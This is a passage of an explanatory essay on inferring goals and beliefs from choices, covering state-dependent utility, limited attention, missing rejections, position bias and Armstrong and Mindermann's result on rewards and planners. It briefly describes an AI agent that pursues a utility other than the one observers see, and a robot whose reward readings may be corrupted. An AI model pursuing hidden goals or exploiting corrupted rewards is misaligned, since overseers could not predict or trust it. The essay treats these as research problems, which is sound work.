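For both teams, probability times value is 1.8 in the harmless state and −0.8 in the toxic one. Adopting is therefore worth 1 to each team, and the test is now worth 0.8 to each.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the general recipe. Suppose a person assigns probability μ(s) to each state s and has utility function u_s in that state. Take any other beliefs μ̃ that give every state some chance, and set

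ũ_s = (μ(s) / μ̃(s)) × u_s

The probabilities cancel, so every option has the same expected utility under the new beliefs and utilities as under the old ones. Even a record of choices between all possible options would fit both.

The two teams choose differently once somebody corrects their beliefs. Suppose a laboratory announces that the chance of toxicity is 30%, and both teams believe it. Adopting is now worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −1 to the sensitive team and 0.7 × 3.6 − 0.3 × 1.6 = 2.04 to the rescaled pessimistic one. A solver would therefore have to distinguish between the teams to predict what each would choose if it were better informed.

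The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, avoids the problem by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. An analyst can then offer a team a choice between two bets, one paying $100 if a cell is harmless and the other paying $100 if it is toxic, and infer from the choice which state the team thinks more likely. But a team that values $100 nine times as much in the harmless state as in the toxic one could prefer the first bet even if it thought the two states equally likely.

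Savage tried to build this assumption into his axioms. One requires that if a person prefers one outcome to another, they prefer it whichever event it depends on. Another requires that the event a person would rather bet on doesn't change with the prize. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains that these axioms aren't enough because they restrict only choices. The original and rescaled versions of a person make the same choices, so either both satisfy the axioms or neither does, and no stricter axiom about choices could change that. Savage knew about the problem and was "willing to live with it until something better comes along", as he told the economist Robert Aumann in a letter that Tsakas quotes.

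It can also be unclear what "the same outcome" means. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-dependent utilities*, point out that Savage's supposedly unique probability depends on which outcomes we treat as constant. Suppose a cell maker is indifferent between winning a dollar if the price of cobalt stays at $1 a kilogram and winning a dollar if it doubles. If a dollar is worth the same to the firm in both states, the firm thinks doubling is 50% likely. If a kilogram of cobalt is worth the same in both, a dollar is worth half as much after a doubling, so the firm must think doubling is twice as likely as not. We can't infer the firm's forecast until we know whether it is the dollar or the kilogram of cobalt that keeps its value to the firm.

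### What survives, and how to recover the rest

Baccelli notes that rescaling leaves a person's beliefs almost completely undetermined but preserves much of what we can learn about their preferences within each state. We can't even tell which states a person considers possible, because someone who thinks a battery fire can't happen makes the same choices as someone who thinks it might but would be indifferent among all outcomes if it did. But multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number preserves their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If a team prefers dense cells to light ones given that both are harmless, rescaling doesn't change that preference.

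For many purposes in decision theory, this is all anyone needs to know about utility. But it is not enough to determine how much a team cares about toxicity, because that depends on how the harm in the toxic state compares with the benefit in the harmless one, and rescaling changes that comparison.

Tsakas uses the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed to show how far an inference can go wrong. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She will pay an insurer at most $10,000 for a policy that pays her $100,000 if he doesn't recover, because she values a dollar far more if he recovers and they can spend it together. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her in both cases would infer that she thought his chance of recovery was 90%. For these numbers to hold, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. That is extreme, but a factor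 of nine would still make a belief of 50% look like 90%.

Some theorists reply that it doesn't matter which beliefs are real, since all the candidates predict the same choices. Tsakas answers that people often want to know the beliefs themselves. The husband's employer, for example, might use his wife's opinion to decide whether to extend his contract.

His solution is to have the wife bet on something else. Suppose her husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a placebo, and she doesn't know which treatment he gets. An experimenter offers her bets on whether it was the placebo. Some bets count only if he recovers, and the others only if he doesn't. Once his health is settled, she presumably doesn't care which treatment he had, so these bets reveal her beliefs in the usual way.

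If she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 40%, her bets will imply a 20% chance that he had the placebo if he recovers and a 60% chance if he doesn't. The overall chance of a placebo is 50%, so the overall chance of recovery q must satisfy 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 0.25. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo gives a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial.

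The assumption that she has no stake in the treatment is as untestable as Savage's, but the experimenter can pick a case where it is plausible. If there is no trial, Tsakas suggests using a prediction from a doctor who has a known chance of being a charlatan. Ordinary adoption records contain no such bets. A solver's developers could create similar ones with toxicity reports that have a stated chance of being pure noise, though few engineering teams would accept this.

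### Options that people never noticed

Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, observes that standard choice data don't separate utility from perception. In the extreme case, a person doesn't know that an option exists. For example, a solver may list twenty designs when the engineer reads only the first five. The log then contains options the engineer never considered, whereas the next section covers options missing from the log.

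If we allow any pattern of attention, we can't infer anything about preferences from choices, because we can always say that people noticed only what they took. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) therefore assumes that removing an option a person hasn't noticed doesn't change which other options they notice. It calls a pattern of attention with this property an *attention filter*. The assumption holds for someone who is unaware of the options they overlook, and for someone who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers or at the first page of search results.

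Under the restriction, if removing an option that the person didn't take changes their choice, they must have noticed that option, so they preferred their original choice to it.

We can apply the rule to the drone maker that chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose it also chooses A when the solver offers all three. Removing B from that menu changes the drone maker's choice from A to C, so it must have noticed B and preferred A to B. No fixed ranking fits these four choices if the drone maker noticed every option, but if we allow for its limited attention, we can infer this one preference.

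We can't infer where C belongs in the team's ranking. The team may rank the designs C, A, B and have overlooked C on two of the menus, or it may rank them A, B, C and have overlooked A when only A and C were available. The ranking A, C, B is also possible. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) count eleven combinations of a ranking and an attention filter that fit these choices, even though the log covers every menu.

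The rule can correct misleading counts of wins. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a customer who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to cordial, but looks only in a supermarket's first aisle. The aisle holds two products, and the shop puts cocoa and cordial there when it has them. She takes cocoa. When the cordial sells out, coffee replaces it in the aisle and she takes that, which shows that she preferred cocoa to cordial. When the cocoa sells out too, tea replaces it and she takes the tea, which shows that she preferred coffee to cocoa. She therefore prefers coffee to cordial. Yet she never buys coffee while cordial is on sale, because the two packets are too bulky to share an aisle. When they are the only two products, she buys cordial. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's criterion, which relies on the choices alone, would rank cordial above coffee.

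We can use the rule to infer a preference only when choices are inconsistent. The van maker in the first section takes B whenever B is available and C otherwise, so removing an option it didn't take never changes its choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that someone who chooses this consistently may have compared every option or may have noticed only the one they took. If we drop the assumption of full attention, we can't infer any preference from the log that had given us the van maker's whole ranking.

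The conclusions also depend on the kind of inattention. Akgün and Gerasimou examine another model, which Juan Sebastián Lleras and colleagues proposed in 2017, where long menus overwhelm people. Someone who notices an option on a long menu also notices it on a shorter one, where they may also notice options they had missed. Under this model, the drone maker noticed A among three designs, so it must also have noticed A when only A and C were available. It chose C, so it prefers C to A, but we can't infer whether it prefers A to B. With the same four choices, we can infer a preference under each model that remains uncertain under the other, and we can't determine from the log which model is right.

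Akgün and Gerasimou tried these models on 277 members of a knitting website, who had each picked a dress from every possible menu of two or more dresses from a set of four, eleven menus in all. A fixed ranking perfectly explained the choices of 195 people. The attention-filter model explained the choices of 75 of the other 82, but an average of 1,932 combinations of ranking and attention filter fit each person's choices. Akgün and Gerasimou then discarded every combination if another had the same ranking but assumed that the person noticed more of the dresses, which left about eight per person.

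Such a fit is weak evidence of inattention because the model also explained the choices of 37% of simulated people who chose at random. In a second experiment, with five ponchos and 16 of the 26 possible menus, it explained the choices of all the simulated people. The older assumption of noisy choice, in which people have a fixed ranking and make a mistake or two, was more informative for most of the 82 people because it usually gave a single answer.

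### Two models that choices do identify

*Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) models attention as random. A person notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), whatever else is on the menu, and then takes the best option they noticed. If they notice nothing, they take nothing. The probability of taking a is γ(a) multiplied by 1 − γ(b) for every better option b on the menu.

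Suppose a team prefers B to C but notices B 40% of the time and C 90% of the time. If the solver offers both, the team takes B 40% of the time, C 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time and nothing the remaining 6%. An analyst who relied on the Boltzmann formula would conclude that the team prefers C. But removing C leaves the rate for B at 40%, while removing B raises the rate for C to 90%. Removing a worse option never raises the rate for a better one, so an analyst can infer the ranking by comparing menus.

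We can estimate attention without knowing the ranking, as Manzini and Mariotti (2012) show in an earlier version of the paper. The chance of taking nothing is the chance of overlooking everything, so for any three options

γ(a) = 1 − √(N(a, b) × N(a, c) / N(b, c))

where N is the rate at which people take nothing from a pair. If the team notices A half the time, it takes nothing from 30% of menus with A and B, 6% with B and C, and 5% with A and C. For B, the formula gives 1 − √(0.3 × 0.06 / 0.05) = 0.4, as it should.

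The model treats every refusal as a failure to notice, even when a team studied all the designs and found none good enough. It also assumes that people notice each option independently. This assumption fails when people read a list from the top, although Manzini and Mariotti cite a study of product brands that supports it.

In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) model a person who, with probability α, deliberates and takes the best option. Otherwise the person chooses automatically, taking each option with a probability proportional to a weight that may reflect how eye-catching it is. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choice rates from menus of two and three options determine α, the weights and the person's ranking of the options.

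In one of their examples, option X looks like the worst of four.

| Menu | Rate for X | Rate for each other option |
|---|---|---|
| X and one other | 40% | 60% |
| X and two others | 31% | 34% |
| X and three others | 28% | 24% |

A person can pick their favourite option, X, less often than each other option on every menu of two or three. In this example, they deliberate 20% of the time and then always pick X. The rest of the time they choose automatically, and X is only a third as likely to be picked as each other option. As the menu grows, the automatic choices are spread over more options, while X keeps the 20% from deliberation. The odds of X against any one other option therefore rise from 0.67 to 0.92 when the menu grows from two options to three. If all choices were automatic, the odds wouldn't change.

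The same comparison also ranks the options below the favorite. Suppose the person prefers Y to Z, and both have the same weight. When only these two are on the menu, Y wins 60% of the time, because it gets the deliberate choices. When X is added, it gets those choices instead, and Y and Z are chosen equally often. The last row of the table is a prediction, since the example's data stop at three options. An analyst who went by the win rates would have expected X to come last again.

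### Why some models are identified

Both models describe the person with a few numbers that stay the same from menu to menu. For four options, the random-attention model has a ranking and four probabilities, while the choice rates from all the menus provide 32 independent numbers. The dual-system model has a ranking and four free numbers, while the choice rates from menus of two or more options provide 17. Because there are many more observations than unknowns, the data can also show that either model is wrong.

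If attention can vary freely from menu to menu, there are far more possible combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention than possible sets of choices. Akgün and Gerasimou calculate that four options allow about 630 million such combinations. Choosing once from each of the eleven menus can produce only 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 different sets of choices. The attention-filter condition excludes many of the combinations, but thousands can still fit one person's choices.

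Recording how often people choose each option, instead of single choices, isn't enough to fix this. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if the probability of noticing an option can change with the menu in any way, their model fits any choice rates. Inferring preferences from choice rates therefore depends mostly on assuming that people's attention is stable across menus, and that assumption needs justification.

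Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, find the same pattern in a model of an AI adviser that misreads menus. They note that the results apply to any adviser. If adding options to a menu never removes anything from the adviser's reading of it, the adviser's recommendations generally reveal only part of its ranking. They reveal the whole ranking under a stricter condition, which amounts to the adviser mistaking a given option for the same particular option every time. Offering the options one at a time then shows which it mistakes for which.

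If the log pools many people, the analyst may also want to know how many of them choose carelessly. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study how far the choices from a single menu can answer this. They assume we know which options each type of person might take. We can recover the share of each type only if we can pair every type with a different option that it might take, so a menu of two designs isn't enough to separate three types of reader, however many people choose from it. If such a pairing exists, different shares lead to different pooled choices for almost any choice probabilities the types might have.

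### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Beliefs matter most when circumstances change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict an AI agent in a new environment without knowing its *world model*, its internal picture of what causes what. They assume a well-informed observer, who sees the utility the agent is trying to maximise and the results of every decision. They also assume that the agent predicts those results correctly in the familiar environment.

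In one example, a medical AI decides whether to treat patients for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In the familiar environment, 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones do well. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at the better level. Two world models give the same predictions for everything observed so far but different predictions for these patients.

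| World model | Do well if treated | Do well if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% |
| Second | 40% | 80% |

An AI with the first model would treat the patients, and an AI with the second wouldn't. The existing data can't rule out either model, because nobody has seen how patients with naturally worse blood pressure respond when a drug improves it.

Observing the AI's behaviour narrows the range of effects it might expect treatment to have on the share of patients who do well, from between −100 and +100 percentage points to between −40 and +80. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which such limits rule out a decision, and show that observations from more environments can tighten them. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

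These are worst-case limits, and causal knowledge can tighten them. For instance, a battery engineer who knows that cold slows the chemistry doesn't have to consider every conceivable effect of a move to Norway. A solver's developers still start with less knowledge than the observer has, because they are trying to find out the team's utility and the team may be wrong about familiar cells as well as new ones. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues something other than the utility the observer sees. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, past behaviour puts no limits on what the agent will prefer in the new environment.

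## Missing rejections and features that never vary

Many records list only the outputs that people adopted. The developers may have deleted the rest to save space, or the solver may learn about people's choices from published designs and products on sale, which rarely come with a list of the alternatives. We can learn little about people's goals from such a record unless we also know what they were choosing from.

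Whether teams prefer cheap cells depends on how the share of cheap cells among those they adopted compares with the share among those they were offered. Suppose 80% of the cells that teams adopted from a solver were cheap. If 80% of the offered cells were also cheap, teams adopted cheap and expensive cells at the same rate. If only 40% of the offered cells were cheap, teams were six times as likely to adopt a cheap cell as an expensive one. If 95% were cheap, teams were nearly five times as likely to adopt an expensive cell as a cheap one.

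These figures come from Bayes' rule. For a design with features x,

P(adopted | x) = P(adopted) × (share of adopted designs with x) / (share of offered designs with x)

P(adopted) is the overall adoption rate. For features that vary continuously, such as cost in dollars, probability densities replace the shares. With 40% of the offers cheap, the ratio of shares is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for cheap cells and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for expensive ones, so cheap cells are adopted at six times the rate of expensive ones. These rates depend on the menus in which the designs appeared, so a cell that the solver always lists beside much worse alternatives will be adopted often whatever it costs.

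### The missing adoption rate

Sometimes the developers know what the solver offers but not how often people adopt it. For example, people may run the solver on their own computers and send back a sample of the designs they used. The developers can find out what a typical offer looks like by running the solver themselves, but they can't count the offers people didn't adopt. They can still infer that teams are six times as likely to adopt a cheap cell, but any overall adoption rate up to 50% fits the record, because a higher one would put the rate for cheap cells above 100%.

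| Overall adoption rate | Rate for cheap cells | Rate for expensive cells | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 2.6 |
| 45% | 90% | 15% | 3.9 |

The last column assumes that teams take or leave each cell according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The gap between cheap and expensive cells is then at least 1.8, and it grows without limit as the overall rate approaches 50%. We can therefore infer from the record which kind of cell teams prefer and the minimum strength of that preference, but not the maximum.

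Ecologists have argued about this problem for years. Museums and citizen scientists record where someone saw a species, but seldom where someone looked and didn't find it. Analysts therefore compare the sightings with a random sample of locations, which corresponds to the offered designs. *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence* (Wang, Samarasekara and Stone, 2022) cites a survey in which about half of all papers on modelling species' distributions used such data. Most specialists hold that, without further information, analysts can estimate only relative probabilities of presence from these data.

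Lele and Keim disagreed, arguing that an analyst can recover the absolute probabilities by assuming a suitable formula, such as a logistic curve, which levels off at 100%. If the sightings show where the curve levels off, the analyst can set the probability there to 100% and work out the rest. Hastie and Fithian replied in 2013 with the example of a logistic curve multiplied by a constant. Halving the probability everywhere leaves the mix of sightings unchanged, so a curve that levels off at 50% produces the same data as one that levels off at 100%. If the true curve levels off at 50% and the analyst assumes 100%, every estimate will be double the true probability. This could easily happen with a solver, for instance if half of all projects lose their funding before the team can adopt anything. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that Lele and Keim's method often performed poorly even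 when its stated conditions held.

One solution is to get the overall rate from another source, as Ward and colleagues' 2009 method requires. Wang and colleagues need only the rate at some locations. In the battery case, if we know that teams adopt every cheap cell, the overall rate must be 50% and the rate for expensive cells about 17%. If they adopt half the cheap cells, both figures halve. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues treated the tenth of locations with the highest predicted values as certain to contain the species. Doing the same for a solver would mean assuming that nobody turns down a very good design.

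### Logged menus and published designs

A solver that logs its own menus avoids this problem, because its developers can count the offers as well as the adoptions. Any option on a menu that the team didn't adopt was either rejected or overlooked. Storing the menus is probably the easiest way to improve an adoption record.

A solver that sees only published or deployed designs is in a much worse position, because it has to guess what else was on the menu. In the third entry of the van maker's log, the thrifty team, which doesn't care about toxicity, chose C from a menu of A and C because C was cheaper. A solver that learns only that the van contains C, and assumes that B was also available, would wrongly conclude that the team paid more for low toxicity, since C costs $15 more per kWh than B and stores less energy.

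Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated mistakes of this kind. In one of their grid worlds, a simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, all of which cross some lava. The program that infers the person's rewards assumes they also considered a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. As a result, its inferences are badly wrong and it plans poor routes.

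In tests with randomly generated menus, the median loss was zero for every type of mistake, because the program usually settled on an equally good route anyway. The largest losses came when the person lacked the best option and the real and assumed menus each contained something the other didn't. In the worst case, the program treats the person's choice as the worst one available and infers roughly the opposite of the true rewards.

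Published designs are also a biased sample of adopted ones. Ecologists have the same problem with species sightings, which cluster in places people can easily reach. Warton, Renner and Ramp (2013), in *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*, include accessibility in their model alongside the environment, then predict where the species lives as if every location were equally accessible. This works best when observers and the species are drawn to different things. With batteries, cost may well affect both adoption and publicity. If firms announce cheap cells three times as often as expensive ones, a sixfold difference among published designs is only a twofold difference among adopted ones, and no one could detect this from the published designs.

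An analyst who never sees the menus may still learn something about preferences. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) gives conditions under which the data identify how people choose from the menus that actually occur. To extend this to all menus, the analyst needs something that changes which options are available without changing what people want, such as a fire at a supplier's factory.

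### Teams that went elsewhere

Even a solver that logs every menu doesn't record the alternatives people have outside the menu. Suppose a team turns down B, at $80, and builds its van with a cell from a catalogue. The team may be thrifty if the catalogue cell cost $70, but it probably cares more about density if that cell cost $100 and stored 300 Wh/kg. The solver logs the same refusal in both cases.

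Shops face a version of this problem in which they don't even know how many customers they lost. Xiong, Talluri and Wang (2026) explain in *Calibrating an Imperfect Auxiliary Predictor for Unobserved No-Purchase Choice* that low sales may mean that many people saw a product and disliked it, or that few people saw it. Their model combines buying nothing and buying from a competitor into a single *outside option*.

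Suppose a solver offers B and C throughout May, and its developers learn that 60 teams adopted B and 40 adopted C. Perhaps only 100 teams used the solver, or 1,000 did and 900 went elsewhere. The developers can find out by withdrawing C in June. Under the Boltzmann formula, if there are only 100 teams and they never go elsewhere, the 40 that would have adopted C switch to B, giving it 100 adoptions. If there are 1,000 teams, most of the 40 also go elsewhere, and B rises to only about 63.

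This works only if equally many teams used the solver in both months. Otherwise, any number of adoptions in June would fit either explanation. According to *Joint Estimation of Discrete Choice Model and Arrival Rate* (2020), a shop that records when each purchase happened can identify its customers' arrival rate if and only if its menus vary enough. Shops get some of this variation when products sell out. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (2026) shows that this can be enough even if nobody recorded when the products ran out. A solver's designs can't sell out, so its developers would have to withdraw one deliberately to create this variation.

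Xiong and colleagues start instead from a rough prediction of how often people choose the outside option, perhaps from another market or an AI model. In their Boltzmann model, making a menu more attractive by one unit lowers the log-odds of choosing the outside option by exactly one. If the predicted log-odds fall by only half a unit, the prediction understates changes by half, and the analyst can correct it. But the analyst can't distinguish a constant error in the prediction from a constant difference in the outside option's appeal. The correction therefore relies on observed features, such as a competitor's prices, to explain that appeal.

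### Features that never vary

Now suppose we have every menu and every rejection, and the team had no outside alternatives. We may still learn nothing about some of the features it cares about. Suppose again that the team's utility is a weighted sum of features:

u = w₁ × cost + w₂ × density + w₃ × toxicity

Choices depend only on differences in utility, so a feature's weight matters only when the feature differs between the options. If two designs are equally toxic, w₃ has no effect on the choice between them. *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data* (2022) gives an example in which traffic splits evenly between two equally fast routes, so any weight on travel time fits the traffic perfectly.

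If the solver filters out every cell above a toxicity limit, and all the cells below it are equally harmless, we can't learn from the log how much toxicity matters to the team. A team that would never use a toxic cell makes the same choices as a team that would use one to save a dollar. If toxicity does vary below the limit, we can learn how the team treats those small differences, but predicting its response to a really toxic cell means trusting the formula well outside the data. The features that everybody agrees are important are the most likely to be missing from the menus, because people write them into rules and filters.

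*A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020) notes that the basic logit model can't include characteristics of the chooser, because these too are the same for every option on a menu. Replacing the weights with a separate score for each design doesn't help with rare choices either. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) points out that the data can't identify the score of a design that nobody chose.

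Features that vary can still be impossible to separate if they always vary together. Suppose that whenever one cell on a menu costs $10 more than another, it also stores 20 Wh/kg more. Here are three teams that would choose the denser cell equally often, again with β = 1.

| Value of saving $10 | Value of an extra 20 Wh/kg | Takes the denser cell at $10 more | Takes the denser cell at the same price |
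|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 10 | 11 | 73% | Over 99.9% |

The log identifies only the difference between the two values, which is 1 for all three teams. One new menu with two cells at the same price would distinguish the teams. If cost and density usually move together but sometimes don't, more data will eventually distinguish them, though it may take a lot. In ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.99 between two features multiplies the data required by about fifty.

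Readers of theoretical guarantees about how quickly an algorithm learns a reward function can easily overlook the problem of features that never vary. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes a common measure of error that counts a mistake about a combination of features only to the extent that the compared options differed in it. If the options never differed in toxicity, an estimate can be perfect by this measure however wrong it is about toxicity. The measure makes sense if future menus will resemble past ones.

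### How a solver narrows its own record

A solver that tries to be useful will make these problems worse. If it learns that teams like cheap cells, it will offer more of them. Once all its cells are cheap, someone who analysed only the new entries couldn't tell that teams had ever cared about cost.

A sensible solver also drops any cell if it has another that is both cheaper and denser, so among the remaining cells, a denser one always costs more. The relationship will rarely be as exact as $10 for every 20 Wh/kg, but the solver has still removed the menus that would most easily show whether a team is paying for density or ignoring cost.

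The order in which the solver lists its designs causes a similar problem. If it puts the best designs first, quality and position vary together. Researchers on search engines usually assume that

P(click) = P(user looks at this position) × P(user finds the item relevant)

According to *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), position can affect clicks more than relevance does. An engineering team choosing among three designs will presumably read them all, but a programmer shown ten code suggestions may read only some of them.

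Suppose the solver always lists B first and C second, and users open B 40% of the time and C 20% of the time. They may like the two equally but look at the second position half as often. They may look at both positions equally often but like B twice as much. Or they may like C twice as much but look at the second position only a quarter as often. If the solver sometimes moves B to second place, we can tell which is true. Users would open it there 20% of the time in the first case, 40% in the second and 10% in the third.

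Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, prove a general condition for when this works. In their graph, each position is a dot, and two dots are connected if the same item has appeared in both positions. Assuming the clicks follow the formula above, they identify relevance up to a common scale if and only if there is a path between every pair of dots. If the dots form K separate groups, K − 1 well-chosen swaps can connect them, but each swap needs enough clicks to give a reliable rate.

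They illustrated the theorem with simulated data in which the positions formed two separate groups. Three standard methods all predicted clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83. After a single swap, all three correlations were at least 0.98. Another fix, which needed no new data, assumed that users look at two neighbouring positions equally often and gave a correlation of 0.975.

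Correcting for more details of the display makes the condition harder to meet, because each combination of details needs its own dot. Chen and colleagues checked a large set of real search logs, taking into account both the position and the type of result, and found 20,704 dots in 2,900 separate groups.

A solver that writes a new output for each problem may never show the same one in two positions. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that similar outputs can substitute for identical ones. In its version of the model, the effects of position and relevance add up on the log-odds scale. If similar items appear in different positions, and relevance changes smoothly with an item's features, the clicks approximately identify both effects. In simulations with a million user sessions, models that used features recovered the effect of position even though the order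 of results never changed. However, the more features the model includes, the fewer items count as similar.

The simulations were less encouraging when the model of the user was wrong. In one test, the ranking system used all 136 features in the data, but the model that learned from the clicks had only 100. That model's estimate of the effect of position was wrong, and the error was larger when the system varied the order less. A battery solver could cause the same error if it listed cells from approved suppliers first and the analyst didn't know about the approvals. Hager and colleagues could reduce the extra error by giving more weight to items in positions where they rarely appeared, but only if the order sometimes varied. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) proposes a correction for fixed orders that uses the randomness in users' clicks.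 The correction depends on good estimates of the click probabilities, and it can't help with a design that the solver never shows.

### Random offers

The most direct remedy is to choose some of the offers at random. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) develops a scheme for doing this in an AI system that uses a fixed ranking rule to select stored memories for its current task. The rule never selects some memories, and randomly changing what is in the store doesn't reveal their value, because the rule still doesn't select them. The scheme therefore fills a few of the available slots with memories chosen at random and leaves the rest to the ranking rule.

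A solver that offers five designs could reserve one place in the same way. Over 1,000 menus, with 200 designs in the random pool, each design would appear there five times on average. That is too few to estimate how often teams adopt each design, but the 1,000 random picks together should vary enough to estimate a few weights. The pool should include designs that the solver would normally drop for being both expensive and light, because they weaken the correlation between cost and density. The solver should also shuffle the order of the designs in some menus.

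One drawback of random offers is that one place in five goes to a design that the solver predicts will be worse. An obviously bad design may also make a team doubt the others, as in Sen's tea example. Random offers can show how much toxicity matters only if some of them exceed the toxicity limit, which the developers can't allow if the limit is there to protect people.

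## Why goals cannot be separated from unknown irrationality

The methods so far all assume we know how people choose. They assume that the drone maker always takes its favourite design, follows the Boltzmann formula, or overlooks designs in a stable pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in two lines that if we must also learn from people's choices how they turn goals into choices, their behaviour cannot rule out any goal. Most of their paper, and most of the dispute it started, concerns whether a preference for simple explanations could solve this problem.

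### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), made up of a *planner* and a reward function. The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It covers everything that turns the person's goals into actions, including beliefs, habits, biases, lapses of attention and any sound reasoning. If p(R) = π, then the pair (p, R) is a *decomposition* of the policy π.

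For the van maker, a state is a menu, and the policy is to take B if it is available and C otherwise. One decomposition of this policy combines a reward that falls as cost rises with a planner that always takes the option with the highest reward. The log rules out a team that cares only about density if the team believes the figures, because A stores the most energy. But if the team thinks A's 300 Wh/kg is a misprint for 100, it would rank B first, then C, then A, and take exactly the same cells. A team that cares only about low toxicity would also take those cells if it had mixed up the toxicity reports for B and C.

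Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this by showing that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. The theorem also shows that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore excludes no reward function, and the only planners it excludes are those that could never produce the observed policy.

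The planner in the proof looks like a cheat, since it takes no notice of the reward. But less peculiar planners cause the same trouble. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare two AI outputs, and assumes that the log-odds of their choosing A over B are

η + β × (u(A) − u(B))

Here β measures how much attention people pay to the comparison, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the more familiar format. Both can differ from one comparison to the next. If people take A 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. This could be because A is better by 1 unit, with β = 1 and no default. It could also be because B is better by 1 unit, with the same β and a default of 2 in favour of A. Xing proves that no number of such comparisons is enough to separate reward, attention and defaults. The model doesn't include anything as strange as a planner that ignores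 reward.

Ten years before Armstrong and Mindermann, the economists Kőszegi and Rabin described a related problem in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. It arises even if people are fully rational, because their well-being can depend on the menu as well as on what they choose from it. Someone may take sweets whenever the menu offers sweets and an apple, yet be happier when there is only the apple, because resisting temptation is unpleasant. Their choices within each menu don't show which menu is better for them. Letting them choose between menus may not help either, since picking the apple-only menu would mean admitting weakness. Similarly, programmers might accept suggestions that they would rather not have seen.

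### Knowing the whole policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we know π perfectly. For the battery team, that includes knowing which design it would choose from every possible menu, under every subsidy, after every possible toxicity report and at every hour of the day. An adoption record contains only a few hundred of these choices, so a solver's developers know far less than Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Even with perfect knowledge of π, they couldn't rule out any goal.

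More varied data cannot solve this problem. If a person were perfectly rational, Amin and Singh's experimenter could determine their reward function, up to its units and zero point, by changing the environment. But the theorem already assumes that we know the person's policy π in every environment, and random offers, logged menus and shuffled lists only improve our knowledge of π.

Asking the team about their goals still requires an assumption about the planner. One commenter on the paper's argument suggested that statements such as "I'd be exercising now if I were more rational" are evidence about the decomposition itself and would exclude the silliest decompositions. Armstrong replied that making a statement is also behaviour. Somebody still has to decide whether the speaker is sincere and knows their own mind, and that decision is an assumption about the planner. AI designers will usually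 be happy to make it, but they can't derive it from the behaviour.

Knowing an agent's internal workings does not always help either. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, describes a simple agent whose whole program we know. It presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its will, like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. The program is the same in all three cases. We face much the same puzzle when someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert.

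### Half of the worst possible loss

A solver that has to act anyway may act on the wrong reward function, and the value it loses by doing so is called *regret*. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots that can't trust their own reward signal. One such robot gets high reward readings when it stands in the shower. The shower may be causing false readings, so the robot might try baking cakes instead. But if any error is possible, the cake readings may be the false ones.

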